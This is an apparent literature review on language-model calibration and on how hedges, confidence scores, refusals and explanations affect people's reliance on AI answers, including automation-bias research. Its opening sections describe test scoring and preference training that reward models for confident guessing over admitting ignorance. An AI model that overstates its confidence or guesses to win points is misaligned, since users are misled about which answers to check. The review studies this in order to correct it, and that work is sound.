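Kalai and colleagues trace the problem partly to *pretraining*, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Some facts follow no pattern and appear too rarely for the model to learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, they expect the pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. A model might have the same difficulty with a rule that appears only on one council's website.

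Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most tests discourage this. They give 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A guess with probability $p$ of being right therefore earns $p$ points on average, which is always more than admitting ignorance earns. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer, but o4-mini still had slightly higher accuracy.

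Their remedy is to penalise wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, where $t$ is a threshold between 0 and 1. Answering is better than abstaining when

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}>0.$$

Multiplying both sides by $1-t$ gives $p(1-t)-(1-p)t>0$, which simplifies to $p>t$. So answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds the threshold.

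With $t=0.75$, the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 points. A model with an 80% chance of being right would gain $0.8-0.2\times3=0.2$ points on average by answering. A model with a 70% chance would lose 0.2 points on average, so it should say "I don't know".

How confident a model should be before it answers depends on how much harm an error would do. Kalai and colleagues therefore want tests to state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that a model can guess when guessing is harmless and otherwise abstain. To do well at many different penalties, a model would need a good estimate of its chance of being right.

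Ordinary scoring can discourage improvements. Four leading models each answered the SimpleQA questions twice and abstained if their two answers disagreed. This reduced errors in every model but also removed some correct answers, so a developer who compared versions by accuracy alone would reject the version that made fewer errors.

The scoring argument is a good explanation of why models guess, and Sadi and colleagues' results fit it, although their study did not test the cause. The argument explains high stated confidence less well. If a test counts only right answers, a correct answer gets the same score whether the model marks it "60% sure" or "99% sure", so the model has no incentive either to state its confidence honestly or to exaggerate it.

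### Whether preference training removes hedges

The training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant may contribute to exaggerated confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared six models before and after this training on a multiple-choice test. Training them to follow instructions raised accuracy by 3.7 points on average but also raised expected calibration error by 13.1 points. The chat format added another 2.7 points of calibration error.

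Part of this training often uses *preference labels*, which record which of two answers a judge liked better. Zhou and others argued in 2024 that this training penalises hedges. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) gives a possible mechanism: human judges often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and reward models trained on their choices learn to score answers the same way. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite Leng and others (2025), who found that reward models often give higher scores to highly confident responses, whether or not they are correct.

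Some preference labels favor hedging. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026) examined labels that AI judges had given to answers about images. The preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the rejected ones. After training on these labels, a model produced 2.3 times as many hedges as before.

Preferred answers might also differ in other ways, so the researchers edited 96 answers to add hedges such as "appears to be" and openings such as "Based on the visual information in the image". The claims stayed the same, but all three AI judges scored the edited answers slightly higher. Because the edits combined hedges with stock openings, the experiment can't show how much the hedges contributed.

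These findings show that preference training does not always remove hedges. They do not refute Zhou and others, because the judges were AI systems and the answers described images. The effect of preference training depends on who or what judges the answers, and probably on the task. If judges reward "appears to be" whether or not the claim is true, more hedging is not necessarily an improvement.

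### Training for calibrated confidence

Training can instead reward accurate confidence directly. Suppose the penalty for stating a confidence $c$ is the answer's Brier score. If the chance of being right is $p$, the average penalty is

$$p(1-c)^2+(1-p)c^2,$$

which is smallest when $c=p$. With a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% costs 0.21 on average, while stating 100% costs 0.30 and stating 50% costs 0.25. Exaggeration and false modesty both cost points.

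According to Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, Lin and others showed in 2022 that fine-tuning (further training on a chosen set of examples) could teach a model to state probabilities that tracked its accuracy well. More recent methods try to restore the calibration, or match between confidence and accuracy, that models lose in training after pretraining. In 2025, Leng and others proposed calibrated reward models, and Xiao and others proposed fine-tuning that accounts for calibration. Luo and others used the pretrained model's better-calibrated confidence to guide the finished assistant.

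A correction that works on average can fail on particular tasks. Michael and colleagues' models were overconfident by 9 points overall, so subtracting 9 points from every stated confidence would remove the average gap. On the life-expectancy test, however, the adjusted confidence would still be 25% for the hardest guesses, where the real chance of being right was 9.6%. For the easiest guesses, it would fall from 80.5% to 71.5%, even further below the real 92.0%. Training that carries over to new tasks has to make confidence respond more to difficulty, which a uniform reduction doesn't do.

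Results from released models also show that good calibration on one kind of question is weak evidence of good calibration on another. GPT-5's confidence was within 2 points of its accuracy on ordinary medical questions but 50 points too high when the correct option was missing. Sonnet 5 was the best-calibrated model on text questions but was still clearly overconfident on questions with images. Neither comparison tests a particular training method. If a maker advertises that its assistant's "90%" can be taken literally, our user would need to see results for local rules, including questions that the assistant cannot answer without knowing which council she means.

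## Whether expressed uncertainty improves people's decisions

An assistant's expressions of doubt improve people's decisions only if they reduce acceptance of wrong answers more than acceptance of right ones. Suppose the assistant tells our user, "I'm not sure, but I think you have 28 days." The hedge may make her less likely to accept the answer. If hedges made her reject the same share of right answers as wrong ones, she would lose 24 right answers from our assistant for every wrong one she avoided.

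Let $\delta$ be the amount by which a hedge lowers her chance of accepting an answer. Suppose the assistant hedges a share $h_w$ of its wrong answers and a share $h_r$ of its right ones. If she reacts to every hedge in the same way, hedging widens the gap between her acceptance of right answers and her acceptance of wrong ones by

$$\delta\,(h_w-h_r).$$

The wording of a hedge affects $\delta$, while $h_w-h_r$ measures *targeting*, or how much more often the assistant hedges when it is wrong than when it is right. The models that Sadi and colleagues tested hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Even if each hedge lowered acceptance by 50 percentage points, the gap in acceptance between right and wrong answers would widen by only about 7 points, and random hedges would not widen it.

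But people may not react to every hedge the same way. If a hedge prompts our user to look up the rule, she will mostly keep the right answers and reject the wrong ones. Even a badly targeted hedge can then help her, though she will make some unnecessary checks.

### Confidence scores

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 people to predict whether individuals in 1994 census data earned more than \$50,000 a year. For each of 40 cases, participants made a prediction, then chose between it and an AI's. They gained 5 cents for a correct final answer and lost 2 cents for a wrong one. Half of them saw the AI's well-calibrated confidence scores, expressed as how many times out of 10 the AI was right about similar people.

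People who saw no confidence scores chose the AI's answer about equally often whatever its confidence. Those who saw the scores chose it much more often when its confidence was above 80%, and slightly less often when it was below 60%. This held even when people had to decide whether to let the AI answer without seeing its prediction.

People responded sensibly to the AI's confidence scores, but their final answers did not become significantly more accurate. The AI was right 75% of the time and the participants 65%, and the AI did better at every level of its confidence. Low scores were a correct sign that the AI might be wrong, but the participants' own answers were on average no better. When the score was high, they mostly agreed with the AI already.

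The researchers tried to give some participants an advantage by hiding marital status, the most useful fact, from the AI and telling those participants it was hidden. This made no significant difference to how often they chose the AI's answer. Without that fact, the AI's accuracy on a separate test set fell only from 84% to 83%, so participants had little reason to trust it less.

Unlike these participants, our user can look up the answer. If the assistant is 60% confident in "28 days" and her own guess would be right 40% of the time, she shouldn't replace its answer with her guess, but she can check the rule.

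People's accuracy can also rise even when they get no better at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues discuss an experiment by Lai and Tan in which people tried to detect deception with help from an AI that was right 87% of the time, compared with 51% for people alone. Showing people the AI's accuracy and explanations of its predictions made them accept more of its answers, right and wrong, which improved their results because the AI was much more accurate than they were.

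The same mechanism might explain a more surprising result in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025), which describes a survey where presenting AI models as more confident than they were could improve people's accuracy. Exaggerated confidence can help people who rely too little on a good adviser, but it would mislead our user about which answers to check.

People's decisions may depend more on their experience with an AI than on its stated confidence. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) cites Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) as finding that stated confidence influenced whether people believed an answer was correct, but that the accuracy they had observed had a stronger effect on whether they accepted it. This could be reasonable, since a user who has seen several answers marked "95%" turn out wrong should stop taking the figure literally.

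### "I'm not sure, but..."

Assistants more often express doubt in words. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), the paper in which Zhou and others argued that preference training penalises hedges, also measured how often people would rely on answers that began with different phrases:

| Phrase | People who would rely on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "While there is some uncertainty, I would guess" | 16% |
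| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

Words can therefore have a very large effect on whether people accept an answer, but they are imprecise. It isn't obvious that people should rely more on "fairly sure" than on "pretty sure". The gap between the two could be chance, because the percentages are all multiples of 4, which suggests about 25 ratings per phrase. A user can use "80%" to decide whether an answer is worth checking, but "fairly sure" helps her decide only if she knows how often such answers are right.

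*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested hedges on 404 people, who answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could use any resources they liked. Three groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. One of these groups saw no hedges. The other two saw hedges on a random half of the answers, in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") and in general terms for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems...").

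| Group | Agreed with the AI's answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with general hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement and increased accuracy. General hedges had smaller effects that were not statistically significant. An exploratory analysis suggested that accuracy rose because people accepted fewer wrong answers.

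Random hedges could help, even though they contain no information about which answers are wrong, because the AI was right only half the time and people did better without it, nearly always by searching the internet. Anything that made them depend on the AI less was likely to help. In the first-person group, people reported using their own internet search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones.

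The hedges may also have made people more cautious about the whole system. In the first-person group, people answered correctly 76% of the time when the AI hedged and 74% when it didn't, and the difference was not significant. If the hedges had helped only on the answers that contained them, the difference should have been larger.

The case for first-person wording is weaker than the headline result suggests. In a direct comparison, the two hedged groups did not differ significantly in agreement or accuracy. Within the general group, hedges cut agreement significantly, from 84.7% to 70.9%, while the drop in the first-person group, from 79.5% to 73.4%, was not significant. First-person hedges did clearly make people less willing to use the system again, with an average rating of 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.36 for general hedges and 3.25 for no hedges.

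Length can also make an answer seem more certain. Steyvers and others (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared language models' internal confidence with people's confidence in the models' answers. People overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Changing the explanations to reflect the models' internal confidence helped people judge the answers' accuracy better. A page of fluent text about parking appeals could therefore make "28 days" seem more reliable than it is, even if the assistant's internal confidence is low.

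### Hedges on known errors and on the model's own doubts

Poelitz and colleagues tested how much targeting matters by using the same hedges in two ways. They used recordings of a puzzle game in which a person sees a target pattern and an AI sees 24 similar-looking pieces. The person describes a piece, such as "the pink spiral", and the AI picks one and places it. In the study, 210 people read these conversations as if they were the person giving instructions. They chose whether to accept each of the AI's moves, undo it, ask for an explanation or give a more specific instruction. Their choices did not affect the game. The AI had picked the right piece in about 36% of the moves.

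Each participant belonged to one of five groups, which saw different information about the moves:

| What people saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's default message | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| A precise description of the chosen piece added | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Description, plus hedges on known errors | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| Description, plus hedges based on the model's own doubts | 60.1% | 50.2% |
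| The default message and the board itself | 64.8% | 30.1% |

With the default message, people accepted right and wrong moves about equally often. The description expressed no uncertainty, but it let people compare the chosen piece with the requested one. It reduced acceptance of wrong moves by 21 points, about half of the total drop from 78% to 36%, and had almost no effect on acceptance of right moves.

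For the third group, the researchers, who knew the correct pieces, hedged about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. This group judged the moves about as well as people who could see the board. Acceptance of right moves fell by 5 points, which was not significant. An assistant that could identify its wrong answers, however, could correct them instead of hedging them.

For the fourth group, the hedges depended on the model's own uncertainty. In a separate request, the researchers asked the model how likely each of the 24 pieces was to be the intended one, and they added a hedge when the probabilities were spread widely enough over different pieces. They hedged 29 wrong moves and 13 right ones. So 69% of the hedged moves were wrong, compared with about 64% of all moves in the study, and people could learn almost nothing from a hedge about whether a move was wrong.

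The next table compares acceptance of the same moves with and without these hedges.

| Type of move | Accepted with the description alone | Accepted with the model's own hedges |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, hedged | 57% | 41% |
| Right, hedged | 87% | 49% |
| Wrong, not hedged | 56% | 62% |
| Right, not hedged | 69% | 72% |

Acceptance of right moves that the model had hedged changed the most, falling from 87% to 49%. But this result comes from only 13 moves, and the researchers did not test it separately. None of the differences in acceptance they tested between this group and the description-only group were significant, so the experiment doesn't show that the model's own hedges did more harm than good. The model's own hedges did work worse than hedges on known errors, because the gap between acceptance of right and wrong moves was 27 points smaller, a significant difference.

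Wording cannot explain that difference, because the two groups saw the same hedges. They also rated the AI's confidence about equally, at 59 and 57 out of 100. Both groups noticed the hedges and responded to them, but in one group every hedge was on an error, while in the other nearly a third were on correct moves.

Many of the model's errors came without high uncertainty, because its uncertainty rose much more with vague instructions than with confusing pieces. When the researchers added pieces that looked like the intended one, errors rose from 19% to 50% but uncertainty barely changed. The model often chose a similar piece and was almost as confident in it as in the right one. Similarly, an assistant might express doubt when a user doesn't name her council, but be confident when it confuses two councils with similar names.

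Newer models did somewhat better. Working from images, GPT-5.5 would have hedged 68% of its wrong moves and 41% of its right ones if it had hedged whenever its uncertainty was above its median. Hedges on known errors lowered acceptance of those moves by about 25 percentage points. If GPT-5.5's hedges had the same effect, they would widen the gap between acceptance of right and wrong moves by about 7 points.

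### Uncertainty about words, steps or whole answers

A single hedge covers a whole answer, even if only one part of it is doubtful. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested whether more detail helps. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with a language model's answers, half of them wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw one of three displays:

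- **Words:** red shading on each word, darker where the model had given the word a lower probability.
- **Reasoning steps:** a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, with an uncertainty percentage for each.
- **Whole answer:** a bar showing one percentage.

| Uncertainty shown for | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 52% | 66% |
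| Words | 89% | 57% | 65% |
| Reasoning steps | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Whole answer | 77% | 55% | 62% |

The shaded words significantly increased acceptance overall, but by about the same amount for right and wrong answers. The other two displays did not significantly change acceptance. No display significantly improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and the differences in accuracy were not significant either.

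It is odd that a display of uncertainty would make people accept more answers. One possible reason is that most words in a fluent answer are easy to predict, so little of it is shaded, and an answer with a few red patches can look safer than one with no shading. The shading can also be dark where the model was uncertain only between two wordings of the same fact.

The diagram of reasoning steps affected checking more than acceptance. People who saw it clicked on sources for 32% of the questions, compared with 56% for people who saw no uncertainty information. They also searched the web less often (25% compared with 34%), even though they were less confident in their final answers. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the diagram as a substitute for outside evidence.

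The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the level of detail. The percentages came from asking the model, while the shading came from its word probabilities, and the displays also differed in design. The researchers argue that this reflects how such displays work in practice. They also didn't correct the figures for overconfidence, and corrected figures might have helped more.

### Probabilities and explanations

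*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared probabilities with explanations on two kinds of problem. In the first comparison, 100 people tried to complete abstract visual patterns. One group worked alone and got 24.6% right. The other four groups saw predictions from an AI that was right on six puzzles out of ten, and got between 53.5% and 60.5% right.

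The group that saw the AI's probability for each option had the highest accuracy, 60.5%, and corrected 37.5% of the AI's errors. A group that saw written explanations from a language model corrected only 16.2%. But neither accuracy nor error correction differed significantly among the four groups with AI help. Each group had only 20 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. The probability and explanation groups also received predictions from different models, so any difference between them might not be due to the form of help.

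The probabilities contained information that people failed to use. After the experiment, the researchers applied a simple rule that accepted the AI's answer when its top probability was far enough above the next one and otherwise kept the participant's answer. The rule would have been right 69.5% of the time, 9 percentage points more than the participants who saw the same probabilities. The researchers did not test the rule on a new group of people.

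The second comparison used law-school admission questions, again with an AI that was right 60% of the time. There were 20 people in each of four groups:

| What people saw | Right predictions accepted | AI errors corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's prediction alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Prediction and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Prediction and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
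| Prediction and ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People who saw probabilities corrected a few more errors than those who saw the prediction alone, but they accepted fewer right predictions and were slightly less accurate overall. ChatGPT-5's explanations led people to accept more right answers and correct more wrong ones. The group that saw these explanations was the only one to do better than the AI by itself, and it was significantly more accurate than every other group. The evidence on error correction is less secure, because the paper gives the same test statistic for it as for accuracy, which may be a copying error.

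Explanations probably helped on the law-school questions because people could follow the argument and notice a bad step. The description of the chosen piece worked similarly in Poelitz and colleagues' puzzle game. For our user, "28 days, according to the city council's page from 2019" may be more useful than "28 days, 80% sure", because she can check whether it is the right council and whether the page is out of date. Explanations don't always help, though. In a separate part of the study, 27 people completed visual patterns in stages. Seeing the AI's prediction raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. When they then saw an explanation, their confidence rose but their accuracy did not.

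### Why the results differ

Suppose a hedge makes someone abandon an answer that has a chance $c$ of being right, in favour of an alternative that has a chance $q$. Her chance of being right then changes by

$$q-c.$$

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people without the AI were right 74% of the time and the AI only 50%, so even random hedges could improve accuracy by making people rely on it less. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, people's own answers were worse than the AI's at every level of confidence, so on average they had no reason to abandon its answer, even when its confidence scores were well calibrated. People working alone on the visual patterns were right only 25% of the time, so they too had a poor alternative to the AI's answer.

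Checking is a good alternative for our user because it would catch nine errors in ten, but it takes her two minutes. How much a hedge helps her therefore depends on how often it leads her to check correct answers. This matters much more for an assistant that is right 96% of the time than for the ones in these experiments, which were right 36% to 75% of the time.

Suppose the acceptance rates from the puzzle game applied to 1,000 of our assistant's answers, 40 of them wrong. With hedges on known errors, she would accept 8 fewer wrong answers than with the description alone, but also 47 fewer right ones. With hedges based on the model's own uncertainty, she would accept 3 fewer wrong answers and 178 fewer right ones than with the description alone. These figures are only an illustration, because people would probably accept more answers from an assistant they knew was this accurate. Still,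 when errors are rare, even a small loss of confidence in right answers can lead to many unnecessary checks.

The effect of wording is harder to judge because none of these experiments compared the same signal expressed as a number and in words. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which people found words more intuitive and often misinterpreted numbers. Giving both might be a sensible compromise, for example "I'm fairly sure (about 80%)", but the number would still need to be accurate.

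None of these experiments varied the stakes either. A right answer earned 7 cents more than a wrong one in Zhang and colleagues' study, and Kim and colleagues paid everyone the same \$5. People who face a real fine for a mistake might respond more strongly to a hedge, and they should if the answer is easy to check. A user who asks about film trivia can reasonably ignore the same hedge. Researchers would have to vary the stakes to find out whether people make this distinction.

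### Refusals

A refusal is the most extreme form of expressed uncertainty. It leaves people no answer to overrely on, but it also withholds any right answer the assistant would have given. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, studied how 599 people rated refusals. Each person saw 18 questions with an AI's responses. The AI refused to answer none, two or four of the questions, depending on the group, and half of its remaining answers were wrong. Some groups also saw a reason for each refusal, such as that the AI had found conflicting information.

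People were most satisfied with right answers. They were more satisfied with wrong answers than with refusals, even though they recognised, on average, that the wrong answers were less accurate than the right ones. When there were two refusals, giving a reason raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91 out of 5, but it had no significant effect when there were four. People's overall ratings of the AI did not differ significantly between the groups.

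Refusals also didn't make people think the AI's other answers were more accurate. People in the experiment were right not to think so, because half of those answers were wrong however often the AI refused. If a system refused mainly when it would have been wrong, people would have good reason to trust its other answers more, but the experiment doesn't show whether they would learn to. It also measured only ratings, so it can't show whether refusals lead to better decisions.

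The ratings could still affect how assistants behave. Nahar and colleagues point out that if developers train a model on such preferences, it may learn to guess when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues found a similar incentive in tests that give no credit for admitting ignorance. In the puzzle game, people who saw only the default message gave the interaction the highest ratings for smoothness, although they could not tell right moves from wrong ones.

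For a user who responds sensibly to hedges, a hedged answer is often better than a refusal. Suppose our assistant is unsure about 50 of its 1,000 answers, and 20 of those 50 are wrong. If it refuses those questions, it leaves 20 errors among 950 answers, or about 2 in 100, but it withholds 30 right answers. If it hedges instead, the user gets an answer that is 60% likely to be right, which she can still use for film trivia. If she asked about a legal deadline, she can check the date against the council's page. A refusal is safer for someone who would ignore the hedge. Even when Poelitz and colleagues put hedges only on wrong moves, people accepted 34% of those moves.

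## Checking an assistant that is usually right

When an assistant hedges about a deadline, our user's best response is usually to look up the rule. But because the assistant is usually right, most of her checks will find nothing. If 4 in 100 answers are wrong and a check catches 90% of errors, she will find an error about once in 28 checks. At \$1.50 per check, each error she finds costs her about \$42. If a better model lowered the error rate to 4 in 1,000, finding one error would take about 278 checks and cost about \$417.

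These figures assume that she catches the same share of errors however rare they are. Research on automation and visual search gives some reason to doubt this. If she caught only seven errors in ten, checking would be worthwhile only when more than about \$54 was at stake, instead of \$42.

### Complacency

*Automation complacency* is poor monitoring of an automated system by someone who has come to rely on it. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported what they called the first empirical evidence that it harms performance. They had 40 people work on a flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. Participants tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for system malfunctions, and they also had to notice when the routine failed.

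The routine's reliability was the share of malfunctions that it detected. It stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than those whose routine varied. But when monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and changes in reliability made no difference.

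The study mainly compared steady with changing reliability, so it is not direct evidence that people miss more errors when errors are rarer. It does suggest that a steady record makes people less watchful when they are busy with something else. If our user sets aside two minutes to look up one rule, she is more like the people who only had to monitor. She is more at risk if she glances over the assistant's answers while filling in a form and answering messages.

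### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to let an automated aid replace one's own search for information. It can lead to *omission errors*, in which people miss a problem because the aid didn't report it, and *commission errors*, in which they follow a wrong instruction without checking it or despite evidence against it.

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who did a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, gives the details of what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while they watched a map and some gauges, and pressed a button whenever certain events occurred. Half of them had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction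 on another six. The students knew that it could fail in both ways and that the map and gauges were always accurate.

| What the aid did | Events | Average correct responses with the aid | Average correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the right instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Failed to announce the event | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

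(The 6.0 comes from subtracting the other figures in its column from the total.)

Students with the aid missed about 41% of the events it failed to announce, while those without it missed 3% of the same events. They also followed about two-thirds of the wrong instructions, although the map or gauges contradicted every one. They still did better overall, because the aid helped them with the other 88 events. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) said the disparity "should set off alarm bells" about cockpit design. That reaction is fair if one missed event can bring down an aircraft, but if all errors are about equally serious, the students were better off with the aid.

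The students followed most of the aid's wrong instructions even though they expected it to make roughly three times as many errors as it did. On average, they thought it was about 82% reliable, when it was 94% reliable. Overconfidence in the aid therefore doesn't explain their errors. The joystick task can't explain them by itself either, since the students without an aid had the same task and missed almost nothing.

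Another study in the report suggests that people make commission errors because they don't look at the other evidence, not because they look and then side with the computer. Seventy students imagined flying a plane whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed the other engine failing. The students knew how reliable each source was and mostly followed the more reliable one. When the two were equally reliable, they had no significant preference for the computer. The choice was hypothetical, but it suggests that our user would believe the council's page over the assistant if she saw both, so the danger is that she won't open the page.

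Alberdi and others warn that the term "over-reliance" can hide the causes of such errors and lead to ineffective remedies, since training and new procedures don't address every cause. Skitka's results with 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs, fit this warning. Having a second person watch the instruments did not significantly reduce omission or commission errors, and neither did telling students that they must verify every instruction or adding the word "Verify" to each one. Explaining both types of error in advance reduced commission errors from 3.8 to 2.6 out of 6 but had no effect on omissions.

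### When errors are rare

A 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, published in *Nature*, tested more directly how rarity affects people's searches. People looked for tools in cluttered images, somewhat as airport staff search X-rays of luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. This rise in misses is called the *low-prevalence effect*. People also tended to stop searching sooner when tools were rare.

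Some reluctance to report errors is reasonable when they are rare. Suppose an odd phrase is ten times as common in an assistant's wrong answers as in its right ones. If half the assistant's answers are wrong, an answer with the phrase is 91% likely to be wrong. If only 1 answer in 100 is wrong, an answer with the phrase is 9% likely to be wrong. A reader should be slower to reject the answer in the second case, though a 9% risk may still justify a closer look.

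There is less evidence that the effect carries over to reading. In a 2018 experiment by Sawyer and Hancock, people handled 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were most likely to succeed when they were rarest. The task involved text, but participants were looking for attacks rather than false statements. People reading an assistant's answers may plausibly also miss a larger share of false claims when such claims are rare, but these experiments didn't test that.

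The effect probably also depends on the type of check. Someone who skims a long guide for anything that looks wrong is searching for a rare target, while someone who compares "28 days" with the figure on the council's page only has to notice whether two numbers match. She could open the wrong page or an outdated one, but if the page lists 14 days, she is unlikely to overlook the difference.

One remedy is to concentrate checks where errors are common. If our user checked only answers about recent court rulings, where the assistant is wrong 31% of the time, errors would no longer be rare among the answers she checked, which might also keep her more alert. But she would almost never discover an error about a common fact.

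### What people say about checking

Many people say they check an assistant's answers. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 people in the United States. Seventy percent thought generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. An open-ended question about whether, why and how people check its results drew 890 usable answers. In 75% of these, people said they check at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always do. Another 18% simply said no.

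Some of the reasons people gave for checking or not checking resemble the rule of weighing the effort of a check against the loss it prevents. They checked when the topic was important or when a mistake would embarrass them at work, but not when they were using AI for fun. Others said that checking takes up the time they were trying to save. Some had checked at first and stopped as they came to trust the answers. They may have become complacent, or they may have been responding sensibly to finding few errors.

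About 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they already know. Kelley and colleagues point out that this misses errors that are hard to detect. A wrong deadline of 28 days would probably go unchecked, because 28 days is a plausible deadline.

The survey also asked people to highlight what they liked or disliked in various notices. They preferred reminders to double-check results to vague statements that AI makes mistakes. Some wanted to know exactly how to check, how often AI is wrong, and which kinds of answer are more reliable. These are good requests, but people don't necessarily act on a notice they like, and the word "Verify" had no effect on Skitka's students.

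Survey results differ on how common checking is. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland. Among those who used language models, 38% said they always verify the output, 51% selectively and 11% never. Ryser and colleagues also cite a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying its accuracy. Differences in the samples and questions probably explain part of the gap. People may also overstate how much they check, since some of Ryser's respondents who said they always verify also admitted to accepting summaries uncritically.

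### What conversation logs record

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied recorded conversations instead. They took 489,283 pairs of an assistant's answer and the user's next message from conversations that users had shared publicly or agreed to release. A language model sorted the users' replies, of which 368,644 engaged with a checkable claim or recommendation. Of these, 28.7% questioned the answer (for example, by asking for a source) or disputed it.

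Only 1.33% of the answers in these pairs contained an explicit web address, while 31.9% appealed in general terms to research, experts or some other outside authority. The second figure is probably too high, because only about two-thirds of the cases in a small audit were genuine. Users may also have seen links that the released records don't include. Even so, many answers apparently implied that they had a source without giving the user a link to it.

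The 28.7% from the logs isn't directly comparable with the 75% from the American survey. The survey figure is a share of people, so someone who checks one answer in fifty counts as much as someone who checks them all. If three-quarters of users each checked one answer in ten and the rest checked none, people would check only 7.5% of answers. The log figure is a share of only the replies that engaged with a checkable claim. As a share of all the replies the model sorted, it would be about 22%.

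The logs also don't record checks made outside the conversation. If our user reads "28 days", opens the council's website and never writes back, the data include neither her check nor the answer. If she returns to ask for help with her appeal letter, her reply counts as acceptance, even though she checked. But a reply such as "Are you sure?" counts as questioning the answer, though the assistant may only offer its own assurance. People can also dispute an answer from memory without looking anything up. So the share of answers that people check could be higher or lower than 28.7%.

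The model's sorting of replies is also uncertain. One person reviewed 200 replies that the model had labelled as questioning and 200 that it had labelled as disputing, and agreed with 89% of the questioning labels and 92% of the disputing labels. Nobody measured how many such replies the model had missed.

The logs are more useful for showing where people question answers. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant replies, users questioned or disputed more than 70% of the answers. These conversations made up 14.0% of those that began with a request for technical help and 12.4% of those that began with a search for information, but only 5.2% of those about writing. One possible reason is that people often discover that code is faulty when they run it.

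Users responded to answers with hedges much as they did to answers without them. When an answer contained a hedge, questioning was about 10% more likely relative to acceptance, and disputing was about 4% more likely. These are only correlations, and assistants may hedge more on questions where users were already doubtful.

### Sources and explanations

An assistant could make checking easier by showing its evidence or explaining its answer. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared these approaches in a study of 162 people, who judged whether 15 AI-generated answers about three science articles were correct. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three passages that best matched the answer, and the third saw an explanation from a language model.

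| What people could consult | Time per correct judgement | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers detected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | 91% | 74% | 85.7% |
| Three passages | 33 seconds | 84% | 81% | 83.1% |
| Generated explanation | 25 seconds | 98% | 40% | 80.8% |

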